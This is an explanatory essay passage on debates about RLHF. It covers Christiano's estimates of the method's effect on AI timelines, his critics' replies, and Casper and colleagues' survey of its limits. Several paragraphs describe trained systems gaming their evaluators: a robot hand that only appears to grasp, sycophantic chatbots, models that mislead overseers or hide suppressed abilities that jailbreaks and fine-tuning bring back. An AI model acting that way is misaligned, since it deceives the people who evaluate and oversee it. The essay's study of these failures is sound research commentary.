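The most common criticism is that the method turned language models into products people would pay for, which brought in money and competitors and left less time to make powerful AI safe. In his essay, Christiano replied that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good responses worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it once it mattered commercially. He also thought that if it had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then have been faster and more abrupt.

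In a footnote, he guessed that his work on the method and on early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

One commenter strongly disagreed, and their exchange shows which assumptions matter most.

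| Question | Christiano | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's impact came from this training? | Little | At least half |
| Would others have developed the method anyway? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not clear |

The commenter's figures imply that the method brought powerful AI at least 4 to 8 weeks closer, if nobody else would have developed the method soon. The commenter also thought ChatGPT had added about \$10 billion to AI investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the commenter put total investment at \$200 billion to \$500 billion a year, which makes the increase 2 to 5%. He then said he was probably happy to agree. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore about how such money affects the pace of research.

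UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch, and the bank's analysts called this the fastest growth they had seen in a consumer internet application. But ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on a better model than most people had tried, so we can't tell from its popularity how much the training contributed.

Christiano cited comparisons he had seen of two earlier OpenAI models, which suggested a "real but modest" difference. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Both models learned from human ratings, so comparing them tests PPO, not the value of human feedback. They may also have had different pretraining data. InstructGPT offers a cleaner test, in which labelers preferred the PPO policy 73% of the time over one trained only on demonstrations. That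 is a bigger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests, although labelers' preferences don't measure commercial value.

The commenter's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without reinforcement learning. If that was right, Sydney showed what a product without the method looked like. Another participant replied that earlier models trained without the method didn't have some of Sydney's faults, which suggested that poor training data had caused them instead.

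The evidence is better on whether others would have developed the method. Böhm and colleagues arrived at a similar method in 2019, independently of OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues also mention researchers who had learned rewards from people to improve dialogue models. These projects make it likely that someone would eventually have scaled the method up. But they were small, and the companies that first applied the method to large models shared staff, so the evidence does not make it likely that this would have happened in time for a product like ChatGPT in 2022.

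Another critic argued that the work either had no effect, because others would have done it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or better has real effects even if it would have happened eventually, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This is a fair reply, but if having the method a year early helped safety research, it also helped the companies building products.

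Later developments weaken his view that the method only made AI more useful and didn't seem to improve the capabilities most relevant to risk. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The rewards come mostly from programs instead of people, but algorithms such as GRPO build on PPO. If experience with human feedback helped companies build such systems sooner, the estimates from 2023 leave out part of the method's effect, though nobody has shown how large that part is.

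Nielsen (2025), an outside commentator, renewed the criticism in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that alignment techniques such as this method make AI acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which attracts more money and talent. He thinks the main danger is the power that advanced AI will give to whoever uses it, even if it always obeys. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. His argument doesn't depend on any flaw in the training, so improving the reward model wouldn't address it. He relies on the same unmeasured effect of ChatGPT on the race between companies and offers no new estimate of it.

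### Does it hide problems?

Critics also say that the method teaches models to look good to evaluators, which hides bad behavior that researchers could otherwise have noticed and fixed. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it. He added that they can have weak evaluators train a model and stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He also doubted that companies without the method would have looked for deeper solutions, since they had many other quick fixes to try first.

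Good evidence supports a limited version of the criticism. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, because from that angle it seemed to be reaching the object. Sycophantic chatbots similarly win approval without giving better answers. Training can also suppress behavior it was meant to remove while leaving the underlying ability intact. Jailbreaks can bring such behavior back, and Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model much more willing to help with dangerous biology.

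None of this shows that the method leaves a model with a hidden hostile goal. Christiano considers it an open empirical question whether such deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make such deception plausible but can't justify being 90% confident in it rather than 50%.

Some of Christiano's critics preferred a pretrained model with careful prompts. They argued that such a model produces only text that people might have written, and that reinforcement learning removes this reassurance. Christiano replied that most of the differences they pointed to already appear after supervised fine-tuning. The difference from the original model is also partly a matter of degree, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model, though not very close if β is small. Casper and colleagues see a drawback in this closeness, because the policy can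 inherit biases from internet text.

### Did it draw effort from harder problems?

Some critics thought safety researchers should have left this method to companies, which needed something like it for their products, and worked on problems that companies would neglect. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* makes the harsher argument that the method does not solve the alignment problem. It adds that an AI able to win conflicts would have to pursue some goal without limit, and that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to pursue that way. But it grants that someone else would probably have invented the method, so its inventors may have made little difference.

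Christiano thought researchers needed to build the basic solution before they could make progress on harder problems. Few people take an interest in how a method might fail if nobody has built it, and building it teaches researchers how to carry out more complicated proposals. OpenAI's project on summarizing books is an example of such a proposal, since it used the same training to help people supervise a task they couldn't easily judge themselves.

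But he conceded that the timing had been wrong. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with a mid-sized GPT-3 model, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the best argument that the work had little impact was that researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and meanwhile studied approaches that worked on smaller models. The first teams were small, with eight authors on the 2019 paper and nine on the 2020 one, and we can't know what they would have achieved on other problems.

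### Which limits can be fixed

Casper and 31 colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF. They call a problem tractable if better practice could reasonably address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. The counts below come from their headings.

| Part of the procedure | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes and unrepresentative labelers | 4, including tasks too hard for people to judge and answers that mislead them |
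| Reward model | 1, the difficulty of evaluating it | 4, including the use of one reward for people who disagree |
| Policy | 4, including jailbreaks and loss of variety | 2, learning the wrong goal from correct rewards and seeking power |
| Training both together | 2, including errors that build up as each affects the other | 0 |

About half of the InstructGPT labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. Casper and colleagues call unrepresentative labelers a tractable problem, because a company can recruit a more representative group. But the company would still have to combine the group's conflicting preferences into one reward, which they call a fundamental problem.

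They describe the distinction as soft, and it depends heavily on how they define RLHF. Their definition requires a reward model, so replacing it with a model of pairwise preferences, as Munos and colleagues did, would count as no longer using RLHF, even though the labels and most of the training stay the same. A "fundamental" problem may therefore need only a modest change to fix. Others would remain under almost any method. For instance, anyone who pays people to judge a model's work has to balance the cost of labels against their quality.

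The evidence behind the entries also varies. For the claim that people struggle to judge hard tasks, Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. For power-seeking, they rely mainly on theory about optimal agents. Their examples from language models, such as sycophancy, are much milder than the term "power-seeking" suggests.

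Christiano and Casper's group agree that simple comparisons won't be enough for systems whose work people can't judge. Christiano hopes to extend the method by giving evaluators help from AI and training models on deliberately difficult cases. Casper and colleagues also suggest such improvements, but warn against relying heavily on any one method. They recommend using several safety measures that fail in different ways, so that one can catch what another misses. They acknowledge that such measures may be hard to find, because many of the problems aren't unique to RLHF. Members of the group, listed as Rando, Wang and colleagues (2025), presented the group's survey at the machine learning conference ICLR.
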